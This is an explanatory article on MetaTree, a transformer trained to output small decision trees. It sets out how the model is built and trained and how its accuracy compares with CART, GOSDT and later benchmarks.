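# MetaTree: a transformer trained to build decision trees

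## Why train a neural network to build decision trees?

MetaTree is a neural network that reads a small labelled table and outputs a decision tree, a short set of yes-or-no tests that anyone can then apply to new cases without the network. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers*, a February 2024 preprint published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research that August. Programs that build decision trees date from the 1960s, and the common ones finish a small table in a fraction of a second. The reason to use a neural network instead is that these fast algorithms have a weakness, and the usual way to fix it has a drawback.

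### Decision trees and greedy construction

A decision tree classifies a case (one row of a table) from its features (the values in the row's columns). Each test in the tree, called a split, compares one feature with a threshold, for example "is the patient's age at most 50?". The split sends the case left or right, either to another split or to a leaf. Each leaf predicts the most common label among the training cases that reached it. The depth of a tree is the largest number of splits a case can go through. A depth-2 tree has at most three splits, one at the top and one on each side, and at most four leaves.

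Most software builds trees with a greedy algorithm, which picks the split that looks best now and does not plan the next ones. The standard example is CART, published in 1984. It measures how mixed the labels in a group of cases are by the group's Gini impurity,

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group that carries label $k$. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. A group with a single label has impurity 0, and an even mix of two labels has impurity 0.5. CART tries every feature and every useful threshold. For each candidate it averages the impurities of the two resulting groups, weighted by their sizes, and subtracts that average from the impurity before the split. It keeps the split with the largest drop, then repeats the procedure inside each group until it reaches a depth limit or a group has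 only one label left. ID3 (1986) and its successor C4.5 (1993) proceed in the same way but score splits by entropy, a different measure of how mixed the labels are.

Greedy algorithms depend on measures such as Gini impurity, which can give credit to a split that doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a split divides ten cases, eight labelled A and two labelled B, so that five As are on one side and three As and both Bs are on the other. A tree that answers with the majority label makes two mistakes both before and after the split, so an error count gives the split no credit. Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24 because one side is now pure. Greedy algorithms are also fast. As van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, a program can sort each feature's values and then find the best threshold in one pass.

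### Where greedy construction fails

Partial credit can mislead, and the smallest example uses exclusive-or, a rule that gives one answer when two binary features agree and the other when they differ. In the table below, the label is the exclusive-or of features $x$ and $y$. The feature $z$ has nothing to do with the rule but happens to equal 1 for exactly one case.

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
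| 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B |

The four cases together have impurity 0.5. A split on $x$ produces two groups with one A and one B each, both with impurity 0.5, so the drop is 0. The same is true of $y$. A split on $z$ isolates one B, with impurity 0, and leaves two As and a B, with impurity $1 - (2/3)^2 - (1/3)^2 = 4/9$. The weighted average is $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, a drop of about 0.17, so CART splits on $z$. A depth-2 tree has one more level, but neither $x$ nor $y$ can separate the remaining B from both As, so the finished tree gets three of the four cases right. A tree that splits on $x$ and then on $y$ gets all four right at the same depth, while CART would need a third level.

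This failure can occur in a table of any size. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, proved a general version for exclusive-or labels with any number of added noise features. If the labels are evenly balanced, and stay balanced after a split on either true feature, a greedy algorithm ranks any noise feature that leaves even a slight imbalance above both true features. Their proof counts mistakes, but the same argument applies to Gini impurity, because any imbalance pushes it below 0.5. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that a greedy tree does little better on exclusive-or than a constant guess unless the number of training cases grows exponentially with the number of features.

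Exclusive-or is a worst case for greedy tree construction, which is why people who design tree algorithms like it. *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests* (2020) reports such a pattern in real data, between short-term and long-term indicators of copper futures prices. Measuring how much worse greedy construction does on ordinary tables requires the best possible tree for comparison.

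### Searching for the best whole tree

GOSDT, which Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) presented in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, looks for that tree. It scores a complete tree $d$ by

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda H_d,$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the tree's loss on the training data (for instance the share of cases it gets wrong), $H_d$ is its number of leaves and $\lambda$ is a penalty per leaf. In the example above, the exclusive-or tree has no errors and four leaves, for a score of $4\lambda$. A tree with the single split on $z$ has one error in four and two leaves, for a score of $0.25 + 2\lambda$. GOSDT therefore returns the exclusive-or tree whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.125.

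Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many candidates. With 20 binary features, there are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ ways to fill the three splits of a depth-2 tree, and about 1.3 billion ways to fill the seven splits of a depth-3 tree. Numerical features add more choices, since each can have many thresholds. GOSDT avoids checking every tree by computing a lower bound on the score of all trees that could grow from a partial one, and discarding them if the bound is no better than the score of the best complete tree so far. It also stores the solutions to subproblems that recur. This saves a lot of work, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

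In practice, depth and the number of features limit exact search more than the number of rows does. With a newer exact method, van der Linden and colleagues found depth-4 trees feasible for 100,000 cases with about 250 binary features. Exact search is therefore often feasible for very small trees, so one can measure how much accuracy greedy construction loses. On 109 real datasets, they found that trees from exact search were more accurate than CART's on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. Zou and colleagues found a similar gap at depth 2, with average test accuracies of 80.5% for an exact solver and 79.0% for CART over 42 small datasets. CART can make up the difference by growing larger trees. When van der Linden and colleagues removed its depth limit, it slightly outscored the best depth-5 trees, but its trees were about five times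 as large, which makes them hard to read.

Zhuang and colleagues also argue for looking beyond exact search because a tree that fits the training data as well as possible may also fit its noise. This concern has some merit, though less than it may seem. Van der Linden and colleagues found that exact search did worse than depth-limited CART on small samples when they left the tree size untuned. When they chose the size using held-out data, exact search did better, including on synthetic data with deliberately wrong labels. The choice of $\lambda$, the penalty per leaf, therefore matters a good deal. Zhuang and colleagues fixed it at 0.001 for their own comparisons. On a sample of 256 cases, each error adds $1/256$, or about 0.004, to the objective. An extra leaf therefore improves the objective even if it corrects only one case, so the penalty does almost nothing to restrain overfitting.

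Neither CART nor GOSDT optimises accuracy on cases outside the training table, which is what users want. CART reduces impurity one split at a time, and GOSDT minimises training loss plus a penalty that someone has to choose. Which of them yields the better tree varies from table to table, and neither carries anything over from one table to the next. Zhuang and colleagues therefore trained a network on reference trees from both algorithms, favouring whichever had predicted better on held-back cases. If tables have enough in common, the network may learn to recognise when a split that looks good on the sample will also work on new cases. In principle, it could then predict new cases better than an exact solver, whose trees are optimal only for the training data.

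Another motive for MetaTree was that a neural tree-builder might fit easily inside larger neural networks. Classical tree algorithms do not, because they make discrete choices, while neural networks are trained by small continuous adjustments. The MetaTree paper mentions this as a prospect for work with language models.

### Transformers and meta-learning

MetaTree is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer represents each item of its input, such as a word or an entry in a table, as a list of numbers. Its layers then update each list using attention, which computes a weight for every pair of items and gives each item a weighted average of information from the others. Training determines how the network computes those weights. After several layers, the representation of one table entry can reflect the whole table, which is what a non-greedy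 choice of split requires. In the exclusive-or example, the column $x$ looks useless on its own, so a method has to consider $x$ and $y$ together. *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) explains that in networks that treat each row as one item, the work of attention grows with the square of the number of rows, because every item interacts with every other.

MetaTree is trained by meta-learning, in which each training example is a whole dataset. The network receives a labelled table and produces an answer, and its parameters are adjusted according to how good the answer was. After training on enough tables, it can handle a new one with its parameters frozen, whereas ordinary machine learning fits a separate model to each new dataset. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) gave good evidence that a transformer can learn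 a procedure this way and does not just memorise its training tasks. They trained one on random linear functions of 20 variables, then gave it example inputs and outputs from new functions. With 40 examples, its error was below 0.001. Using the closest of the 32 million functions from its training would have given an error of about 0.2.

### Predictions or a model

Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on random decision trees of depth 4. Given 100 examples from an unseen tree, it predicted the tree's outputs better than greedy tree learning or boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small trees. The transformer had an advantage because its training trees came from the same random source as the test trees, and the researchers limit their claim to that source. The network also never outputs a tree. It takes the examples and one new case and returns a predicted value for that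 case, so any information about the underlying tree stays in its activations.

TabPFN, the best-known transformer for tables, has the same form. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it once (*TabPFN*, 2022), for 20 hours on eight graphics processors, using about nine million artificial datasets. Given a labelled table and some unlabelled cases, the network labels those cases in a single pass, in under a second. The 2022 version accepted up to 1,000 training cases, 100 numerical features and 10 classes. Networks of this family, called tabular foundation models, have since become very strong, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) ranks TabPFN and a relative, TabICL, among the best current methods for predicting from tables. They are the obvious choice for someone who wants only accurate labels.

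Transformers such as TabPFN predict labels without producing a separate model that people can inspect. A doctor who asks why TabPFN gave a patient a certain label can only probe a large network that needs the training table for every prediction. A depth-2 tree consists of three tests and four answers, so the doctor can follow it by hand, dispute a threshold or apply it on paper. Zhuang and colleagues therefore asked whether a transformer can "directly produce models rather than predictions". MetaTree builds one tree for each training table, and that tree classifies later cases without the transformer.

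### The authors

Yufan Zhuang led the project as a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego. Zhuang (2026) reprints the paper as a chapter of the thesis *Learning to Learn with Language Models*, which describes Zhuang as "the primary investigator and lead author". The co-authors are Liyuan Liu, Chandan Singh and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research and Jingbo Shang of San Diego, Zhuang's supervisor. Zhuang dates the collaboration with Singh to an internship at Microsoft Research in the second year of the doctorate. Singh's staff page lists Zhuang as a student Singh helped to mentor in 2023, with "Making trees with transformers" as the topic.

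Singh had worked on decision trees for some years, always with others. The imodels package collects interpretable models for programmers, and the MetaTree paper used its version of C4.5 as a comparison. Hierarchical shrinkage adjusts a finished tree by pulling each leaf's prediction towards the averages of the larger groups above it, which makes the predictions of small leaves less erratic. FIGS grows several small trees at once and adds up their outputs. Tree prompting uses a decision tree to steer a language model. Each split is a question put to the model, and the answer determines the next question. MetaTree was later tested on thirteen datasets from the tree-prompting work.

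## How does MetaTree turn a table into a tree?

MetaTree builds a tree one split at a time. For each split, the network reads the rows that have reached that point in the tree and gives every cell of the table a score. The highest-scoring cell defines the split, with its column as the feature and its value as the threshold. If that cell is in the age column and holds 50, the split tests whether the patient's age is at most 50.

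The configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share trained networks, limits the table to 256 rows, 10 features and 10 different labels. A full-sized table has 2,560 cells to score.

### From a table to one split

The first step is to rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that ages in years and incomes in dollars have a similar range. Zhuang and colleagues also add a little random noise to categorical features, because they trained the network mostly on continuous numbers and found that the noise improves results on discrete ones.

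The network then turns each cell into a list of 768 numbers. For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, with value $x_{ij}$ and row label $y_i$, it computes

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\left(x_{ij}\,w + u_{y_i} + r_i + c_j\right).$$

Here $w$ is a learned vector that all cells share, $u_{y_i}$ is a learned vector for the row's label, $r_i$ and $c_j$ are learned vectors for the row's and column's positions, and MLP is a small two-layer network. Every cell therefore carries its row's label from the start. The formula has no term for column names, so the network's input does not identify a column as holding ages, for example.

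The position terms keep cells distinguishable after the later layers have mixed information from all over the table. Since the order of rows and columns usually means nothing, Zhuang and colleagues shuffled both during training to teach the network to ignore it. This makes the network less sensitive to order but doesn't guarantee that the same table with its columns rearranged will produce the same tree.

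The cells then pass through 12 transformer layers. The layers follow the design of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, but the network's roughly 150 million parameters come from training on tables alone. Each layer uses attention to give each cell information from the other cells in its column, which hold the same feature for other cases, and from the other cells in its row, which hold the other features of the same case. The layer adds both results to the cell's current list of numbers and passes the sum through another small network.

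Stacking these layers lets the network combine features. In the exclusive-or table, one layer can combine the value in a cell of column $x$ with the value of $y$ from the same row, and the next layer can compare that combination with the labels of other rows.

Limiting attention to rows and columns also reduces computation. A table with $n$ rows and $m$ features has $n^2$ pairs of cells within each column and $m^2$ within each row, for a total of $n^2m + m^2n$. (The paper gives the complexity as $n^2 + m^2$, which counts only one column and one row.) With 256 rows and 10 features, the total is 655,360 + 25,600 = 680,960 pairs. Attention between all cells would need $n^2m^2$ = 6,553,600 pairs, nearly ten times as many. Most of the 680,960 pairs are within columns, so doubling the number of rows to 512 would roughly quadruple the total. Zhuang and colleagues cite this growth in memory and run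 time as the reason for the size limits.

After the last layer, the network reduces each cell's 768 numbers to a single score between 0 and 1.

### From one split to a whole tree

The first split divides the rows into two groups. The program then calls the same network once for each group, masking the other group's rows, to get another split. It repeats this until the tree reaches the depth the user set. A depth-2 tree takes three calls and a depth-3 tree takes seven. The network supplies only the splits. Each leaf takes the majority label of the training rows that reach it, as in CART.

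The network's input doesn't include the number of levels still to come, so users can request trees deeper than the depth-2 trees Zhuang and colleagues trained it on. But the right split depends on how many levels are left. A first split can look useless and still be right if it sets up a good second one, as in the exclusive-or example, while a last split has to separate the labels by itself. In training, the network always chose a first split from a complete table and a last split from a masked one. The second level of a depth-3 tree also starts from a masked table, so the network may choose that split as if it were the last.

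### The training target

Zhuang and colleagues trained the network to imitate reference trees from CART and GOSDT. A depth-2 reference tree provides up to three examples, one for each split. The obvious target would be a table with a 1 in the cell that matches the reference split and a 0 everywhere else. They used a smoother one. If the reference tree splits feature $j^*$ at threshold $v^*$, the target for a cell with value $x$ is

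$$M = \begin{cases} \exp\left(-\dfrac{(x - v^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) & \text{in column } j^*,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{in every other column.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the target falls as $x$ moves away from the threshold. Zhuang and colleagues used 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation on the rescaled features. For a reference threshold of 0.30, the targets are as follows.

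| Value in column $j^*$ | Distance from 0.30 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

A single marked cell would mislead the network because many cells can stand for the same split. Take a yes-or-no feature for which 128 of the 256 rows have the threshold value. Choosing any of those 128 cells produces exactly the same split, but a target with a single 1 would count 127 of them as mistakes. The training loss for a cell with target $M$ and score $p$ is the binary cross-entropy,

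$$-M \log p - (1 - M)\log(1 - p),$$

which is smallest when $p = M$. For cells that the network can't tell apart, the best score is the average of their targets, here 1/128, or about 0.008. That is barely above the 0 that it should give to a cell in the wrong column. With the smoothed target, all 128 cells have a target of 1.

The smoothing works only within one column. If two features are nearly identical, splitting on either may be equally good, but the target is 0 for every cell of the feature the reference tree didn't use.

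### The training data

The tables came from 632 public classification datasets in two collections, OpenML and the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. Zhuang and colleagues required each dataset to have at least 1,000 rows, at most 256 features, at most 10 classes, fewer than 100 categorical features and no missing values. They picked 91 datasets at random to test the finished network and kept these and their variants out of training, which left 541 datasets.

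The researchers used 70% of the rows in each training dataset to build trees and 30% to test them. They drew 256 rows and 10 features at random from the 70%, built two depth-2 trees, one with CART and one with GOSDT, and recorded how accurately each classified the test rows. They did this 10,000 times for each of the 541 datasets, which produced 10,820,000 trees. The training material also included 10,000 trees for artificial exclusive-or tables in which they had flipped 15% of the labels.

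Zhuang and colleagues measured an average of 26 seconds per GOSDT tree, so building 5.41 million of them one after another would take about four and a half years. To produce training trees faster, Hpone Myint, Wu and colleagues (2025) at the bank Capital One retrained the MetaTree architecture on artificial tables in *Towards Scalable Meta-Learning of near-optimal Interpretable Models via Synthetic Model Generations*. They generated each table from a random network of causes and effects, fitted a CART tree to it, replaced the labels with the tree's own predictions and then added 5% label noise. The CART tree is then close to the best possible tree for the new labels, so no search is needed. They discarded tables in which one class was too dominant or CART's accuracy was 70% or less. Producing a tree took under a second at any depth, and training on 20 million examples took about 32 hours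 on eight A100 graphics processors.

This shortcut probably removes much of what the network was meant to learn from GOSDT. A greedy algorithm found every reference tree, so the network will rarely be trained on a table where the best first split looks useless on its own.

### Two phases of training

For the first 1 million steps, the network imitated only GOSDT trees. For the next 3 million, it imitated whichever of the two trees had classified the test rows more accurately. Zhuang and colleagues chose this order because imitating an exact solver is already hard, and the second phase also requires the network to predict which algorithm's tree will do better on new cases. Each step used 128 examples, for a total of 512 million, so training repeated every tree many times.

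The choice between the two trees is noisy for the smallest datasets. A dataset of 1,000 rows has only 300 test rows, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. When two trees are about equally good, chance can determine which one the network imitates.

### Which design choices mattered

To check their choices, Zhuang and colleagues trained variants of the network, each with one thing changed. The table shows the change in average accuracy on the held-out datasets, in percentage points.

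| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| One phase of training (better tree only) | −0.79 ± 0.14 |
| Labels replaced by the reference tree's predictions | −2.78 ± 0.23 |
| No position terms | −0.87 ± 0.04 |
| Wider smoothing ($\sigma = 0.1$) | −0.19 ± 0.06 |
| Narrower smoothing ($\sigma = 0.01$) | −0.33 ± 0.10 |

Performance fell most when the training labels were replaced with a depth-2 tree's predictions, which meant that a depth-2 tree could classify every training table perfectly. Small trees rarely fit real tables this well. The network probably did worse because it had no practice finding useful splits when no small tree could fully explain the labels.

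Hpone Myint and colleagues found something similar when they varied the noise in their artificial labels. Accuracy rose as they increased the noise from 10% to 30%, where it peaked at about 68%. It fell to about 66% at 40% noise, and at 50% the network failed to learn and stayed around 56%. Because two groups with different training tables found that some label noise helps, this is the best-supported of the design findings.

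The other differences are small, and there are reasons not to rely on them too much. All of these figures are for ensembles, in which 100 trees vote on each case, so they may not apply to the single tree that a person would read. To save computing time, Zhuang and colleagues also trained the networks in these comparisons for 2 million steps, half as many as for the final network. They also compared the variants on the same 91 datasets as in the final test. If the results guided their choice of settings, the final scores are too high, though probably only slightly, because they compared so few variants.

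Zhuang and colleagues didn't report how the number of layers affects accuracy. Hpone Myint and colleagues compared networks with 1 to 12 layers, training each on 100,000 examples, and the best had two layers. Those with four or more learned quickly but then got slightly worse. That doesn't show that 12 layers are too many for MetaTree, which was trained on far more data. In the same study, a network trained on 100,000 examples began to overfit after about 40,000 steps, while those trained on 5 million or more remained stable. The most accurate network was trained on 20 million.

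### Training without reference trees

Imitation is limited because the network learns only from trees that CART and GOSDT produce. Early in the project, Zhuang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the network proposed splits and was rewarded for how accurately the tree classified new cases. They trained it this way 30 times on the simplest exclusive-or problem, with two features and no noise. Training was unstable and rarely reached 95% accuracy, while imitation quickly reached 97% or 98%. They blamed the large number of possible splits and the sparse reward, and left the approach for later work.

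*MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) presents another way to train without reference trees. Its transformer outputs all the splits and leaves of a depth-5 tree at once, and is trained on how well that tree predicts the labels. A small change to the network usually leaves the tree's yes-or-no tests unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't show which way to adjust them. MotherTree therefore uses the real tests to make predictions, but calculates the adjustments as if the tests were smooth. This lets it train on artificial tables without first building a tree for each one, so the quality of reference trees doesn't limit its performance. However, MotherTree fixes the shape of the tree in advance, whereas MetaTree can keep adding levels.

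### Using the released model

Zhuang and colleagues released the code and the trained network under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and change them. Hugging Face's *MetaTree* page shows how to run the network from Python. The user installs the metatreelib package and downloads the weights, which take up about 300 megabytes. The example then loads a credit dataset, sets aside 30% of the rows for testing, and picks 10 features and 256 training rows at random. The user sets the depth to 2 and calls the network, which returns the feature and threshold for each split. The program can print these or use the tree to classify the test rows.

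To build an ensemble, which the package calls a forest, the user repeats the sampling and adds each new tree. Random sampling suits an ensemble because different trees can cover different features, but it is a poor way to get a single tree to read. In a table with 30 features, a random choice of 10 leaves out the most useful feature two times in three, so for a single tree it is better to choose the columns deliberately before calling the network.

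## Do its trees predict better than those of standard algorithms?

In the original paper's tests, MetaTree's trees predicted new cases better than those of CART, GOSDT and two other standard algorithms on most datasets. Two later tests by other groups found no such advantage. One, on the same 91 held-out datasets, measured almost the same average accuracy for MetaTree and CART. The other used MetaTree to build much deeper trees than those it was trained on, and CART did clearly better.

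### The authors' tests

For each held-out dataset, Zhuang and colleagues set aside 30% of the rows for testing, drew random samples from the rest, and used MetaTree and four other algorithms to build trees from those samples. They ranked the algorithms on each dataset by test accuracy, with 1 as the best. The table gives each algorithm's average rank for single trees, with its number of first places in brackets.

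| Algorithm | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTree | 1.34 (72) | 1.25 (76) | 1.25 (76) |
| GOSDT | 2.68 (13) | out of memory | out of memory |
| CART | 3.30 (2) | 2.65 (5) | 2.79 (6) |
| ID3 | 3.30 (2) | 2.57 (8) | 2.51 (5) |
| C4.5 | 4.36 (2) | 3.53 (2) | 3.44 (4) |

MetaTree predicted best on about four in five datasets at every depth, although it was trained only on depth-2 trees. At depths 3 and 4 it was compared only with greedy algorithms, not with exact search.

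In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Zhuang and colleagues found that MetaTree outperformed CART at depth 3 in ensembles but not as a single tree. They doubled the training from 2 million to 4 million steps before the August version, which probably explains its better result at depth 3.

The researchers also combined up to 100 trees by majority vote and plotted the average accuracy. At depths 2 and 3, MetaTree stayed ahead as the ensembles grew. At depth 4, it led with one tree or a few, but CART and ID3 caught up in larger ensembles. The ensemble results matter less for MetaTree's purpose than the single-tree results, because 100 depth-4 trees can have 1,500 splits in total, too many for a person to read.

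Results were similar on the thirteen tree-prompting datasets. Their features are a language model's yes-or-no answers to questions about a text, and the label is the text's category. MetaTree's average rank was 1.08 at depth 2, 1.31 at depth 3 and 1.15 at depth 4, and its ensembles were ahead at almost every size.

At depth 2, MetaTree's average rank of 1.08 over 13 datasets means it ranked first on twelve and second on one, yet the paper lists only 7 first places for it. Ties explain the difference. The average ranks of the five algorithms add up to 13, whereas without ties they would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Tied algorithms therefore seem to have shared the better rank, while only one of them was counted as first. If so, MetaTree was best or joint best on twelve datasets, and on five of those a rival with the same accuracy was counted as first instead. Ties are likely on such data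 because yes-or-no features allow few different splits, so several algorithms can easily arrive at the same small tree.

### What the held-out datasets contain

Zhuang and colleagues describe the 91 held-out datasets as real-world data, but at least 51 of them look artificial, judging by their names.

| Name begins with | Datasets | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| BNG | 22 | Samples from a statistical model of a real dataset |
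| fri | 20 | Formulas devised for testing regression methods |
| RandomRBF | 5 | Generator of artificial data streams |
| Hyperplane | 2 | Generator of artificial data streams |
| SEA | 2 | Generator of artificial data streams |

Artificial tables can still be a fair test of whether the network handles data it hasn't seen. Variants of the held-out datasets were kept out of training, and the list is consistent with that, since it includes both pendigits, a table of handwritten digits, and its artificial copy, BNG pendigits. But the 91 datasets are far from 91 separate pieces of evidence. The 20 fri tables all have 1,000 rows and differ mainly in their number of features and a setting of the generator. An algorithm that happens to suit that generator could rank first on all 20, which would be close to a single success.

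This also weakens the paper's significance test. According to the test, if MetaTree and a rival were equally good, a gap in rank as large as those on the 91 datasets would arise by chance less than once in ten million times. The true odds are less extreme because the calculation treats the datasets as independent. MetaTree's advantage on these datasets is still too consistent to be luck, but it is weaker evidence about hospital or bank records than a count of 91 suggests.

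Many of the datasets are also a poor match for very small trees. A depth-2 tree has four leaves, so it can predict at most four labels, but 25 of the datasets have more than four classes, and ten of those have ten classes. With ten equally common classes, even a tree with perfect splits can't exceed 40% accuracy. This limit is the same for every algorithm, and it lowers average accuracy and leaves less room for differences on those datasets. Ensembles can exceed this limit because their trees can predict different classes.

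The samples were small compared with the full datasets. At least 27 of the held-out datasets have a million rows, and MetaTree can take only 256 rows as input at a time. Someone with a dataset that large could run CART on all of it, so even if MetaTree clearly beat CART on samples of equal size, that wouldn't make it the better choice for the full dataset.

### Memory and run time

Zhuang and colleagues measured how long MetaTree takes to build a single tree on a graphics processor. The figures for GOSDT cover only the runs that finished.

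| | CART | GOSDT | MetaTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, depth 2 | 0.047 s | 26.44 s | 0.090 s |
| Mean memory, depth 2 | 0.82 MB | 147 MB | 2,420 MB |
| Mean memory, depth 3 | 0.79 MB | 15,616 MB | 2,424 MB |
| Failed runs, depth 2 | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Failed runs, depth 3 | 0% | 86.8% | 0% |

MetaTree was nearly 300 times as fast as GOSDT and about half as fast as CART. Almost all of its memory use is the fixed amount needed to hold and run the network, so it hardly changes with tree depth. MetaTree needs about 3,000 times as much memory as CART, but any modern graphics processor has enough.

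GOSDT's failures at depth 3, on a workstation with 125 gigabytes of memory, reflect the kind of data as well as the algorithm. GOSDT works with yes-or-no features, so a program first has to turn each numerical column into a set of questions, such as whether the value is at most 3. Ten columns with 256 distinct values each could produce up to 2,550 questions. The authors reduced that number by using another tree method to choose promising thresholds, but most runs still failed. Hpone Myint and colleagues found in a timing test that GOSDT reached depth 6 in just under 200 seconds, and that its run time rose exponentially with the number of binary features. Exact search beyond depth 2 is therefore possible when there are few enough questions, and a comparison with MetaTree at depth 3 could have used a coarser set of thresholds.

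### The Capital One test

Hpone Myint and colleagues at Capital One, who retrained the MetaTree architecture on artificial tables, also tested the original network and presented the results at a 2025 workshop on generative AI in finance. They used the same 91 held-out datasets, split each one randomly into training and test rows ten times, and gave every algorithm the same splits. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

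| Trees | MetaTree | Retrained MetaTree | CART | GOSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.08 | 64.43 | 65.02 | 65.24 |
| 5 | 67.83 | 67.55 | 68.14 | 66.70 |
| 10 | 67.69 | 67.07 | 68.06 | 66.46 |
| 30 | 70.47 | 69.56 | 70.53 | 69.43 |

With one tree, MetaTree beat CART by 0.06 percentage points and lost to GOSDT by 0.16. In ensembles of all three sizes, CART was slightly ahead of MetaTree.

The test was probably precise enough to detect a modest advantage, despite standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points. One would expect errors of this size from the spread in difficulty among the datasets, since some have two classes and others ten. That spread affects all the algorithms alike and largely cancels out when one compares them on the same rows. An average advantage of two points over CART would very likely have shown up.

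The retrained network scored 0.3 to 0.9 points below the original at every size, which Hpone Myint and colleagues reasonably call comparable. It also scored 0.6 to 1.0 points below CART every time, as one might expect since all its reference trees came from CART. It beat GOSDT in the ensembles.

These researchers' own work builds on MetaTree, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. This makes their finding of no advantage more credible than it would be in a paper promoting a rival method.

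### Why might the two tests disagree?

Part of the disagreement may come from the use of ranks. An algorithm gets the same rank whether it wins by a tenth of a point or by ten points. If MetaTree beat CART by 0.5 points on 72 of 91 datasets and lost by 1.6 points on the other 19, its average advantage would be only 0.06 points, the same as in the Capital One test. Both results could therefore be right for single trees.

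Ranks can't explain why the two papers' results differ for ensembles, because both papers used average accuracy there. Zhuang and colleagues found MetaTree clearly ahead at depth 2, so something else must differ between the tests. The possible causes below are conjecture, because the Capital One paper gives neither the depth of the trees nor the number of rows and features in each sample.

Depth could matter because the greedy algorithms caught up with MetaTree in large ensembles of depth-4 trees. But the authors found MetaTree well ahead with single trees at that depth, so a deeper setting would explain only half of the Capital One result. The inclusion of GOSDT also suggests shallow trees, since it often failed at depth 3 in the authors' tests. The accuracies don't show which depth was used, because values between 65% and 71% fall within the range the authors plotted for all three depths.

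The researchers may also have prepared the data differently. MetaTree was built for standardised features, with a little noise added to categorical ones. Rescaling makes no real difference to CART, so a mistake in this step would hurt only MetaTree. The choice of columns could also matter, especially for the datasets with more than ten features.

A third possibility is that the Capital One group ran an earlier version of the trained network. This explanation is the weakest, because even the February network beat CART in the authors' tests at depth 2, and in ensembles at depth 3.

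In both tests, GOSDT did better than CART with a single tree and lost that lead as the ensembles grew. Since these standard algorithms followed a similar pattern in both tests, the difference in MetaTree's results probably comes from how each group ran it. If so, the authors may have measured a real advantage that depends on settings other users could easily miss. Someone who installs the package today can't count on getting better trees from it than from CART.

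### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and Johansson tested MetaTree and other algorithms in their October 2026 paper on MotherTree, using 64 classification tasks from two public collections, TabArena and a small version of OpenML-CC18. Each algorithm received at most 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,000 training rows and built a single tree of depth 5 or less. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

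They measured performance by AUC. With two classes, this is the chance that the tree scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Tasks | Algorithm | 100 rows | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena, two classes (30) | CART | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
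| | MetaTree | 0.614 | 0.632 | 0.640 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| TabArena, more classes (8) | CART | 0.748 | 0.779 | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| | MetaTree | 0.703 | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.681 |
| OpenML, two classes (17) | CART | 0.709 | 0.759 | 0.780 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| | MetaTree | 0.687 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| OpenML, more classes (13) | CART | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| | MetaTree | 0.697 | 0.731 | 0.744 | 0.734 | 0.737 |

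(Four tasks appear in both collections, so the group sizes add up to 68.)

CART was ahead in all 20 comparisons, and in every group its lead was larger at 1,000 rows than at 100. Much of that growth comes from MetaTree's limit of 256 rows, which forced it to discard most of the additional data. CART used that data and kept improving on three of the four groups.

MetaTree could read every row at 100 and 200 rows, so the row limit can't explain the results there. CART already led by 0.02 to 0.07 at 100 rows. One likely reason is depth, since a full depth-5 tree has 31 splits and MetaTree had trained on trees with only three. It also reads only 10 features, so on wider tables it had less information than CART at every sample size.

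The researchers also tuned CART, trying different values for the smallest number of rows it could split or leave in a leaf, but ran MetaTree with fixed settings. This tuning matters a lot with little data. If 100 rows are spread over 32 leaves, each leaf gets about three, which is too few for a reliable label. Requiring at least five rows per leaf would limit CART to 20 leaves.

Using AUC may also have lowered MetaTree's scores, depending on how the researchers scored its leaves. Suppose a tree sorts 100 cases, 10 of them positive, into two leaves. One leaf holds 80 cases, 4 of them positive, and the other holds 20, 6 of them positive. If the tree outputs the share of positives in each leaf, it ranks cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72. If it outputs only each leaf's majority label, both leaves predict "negative" and the AUC is 0.5. The MetaTree paper describes leaves that give majority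 labels, but whether this affected the benchmark is conjecture.

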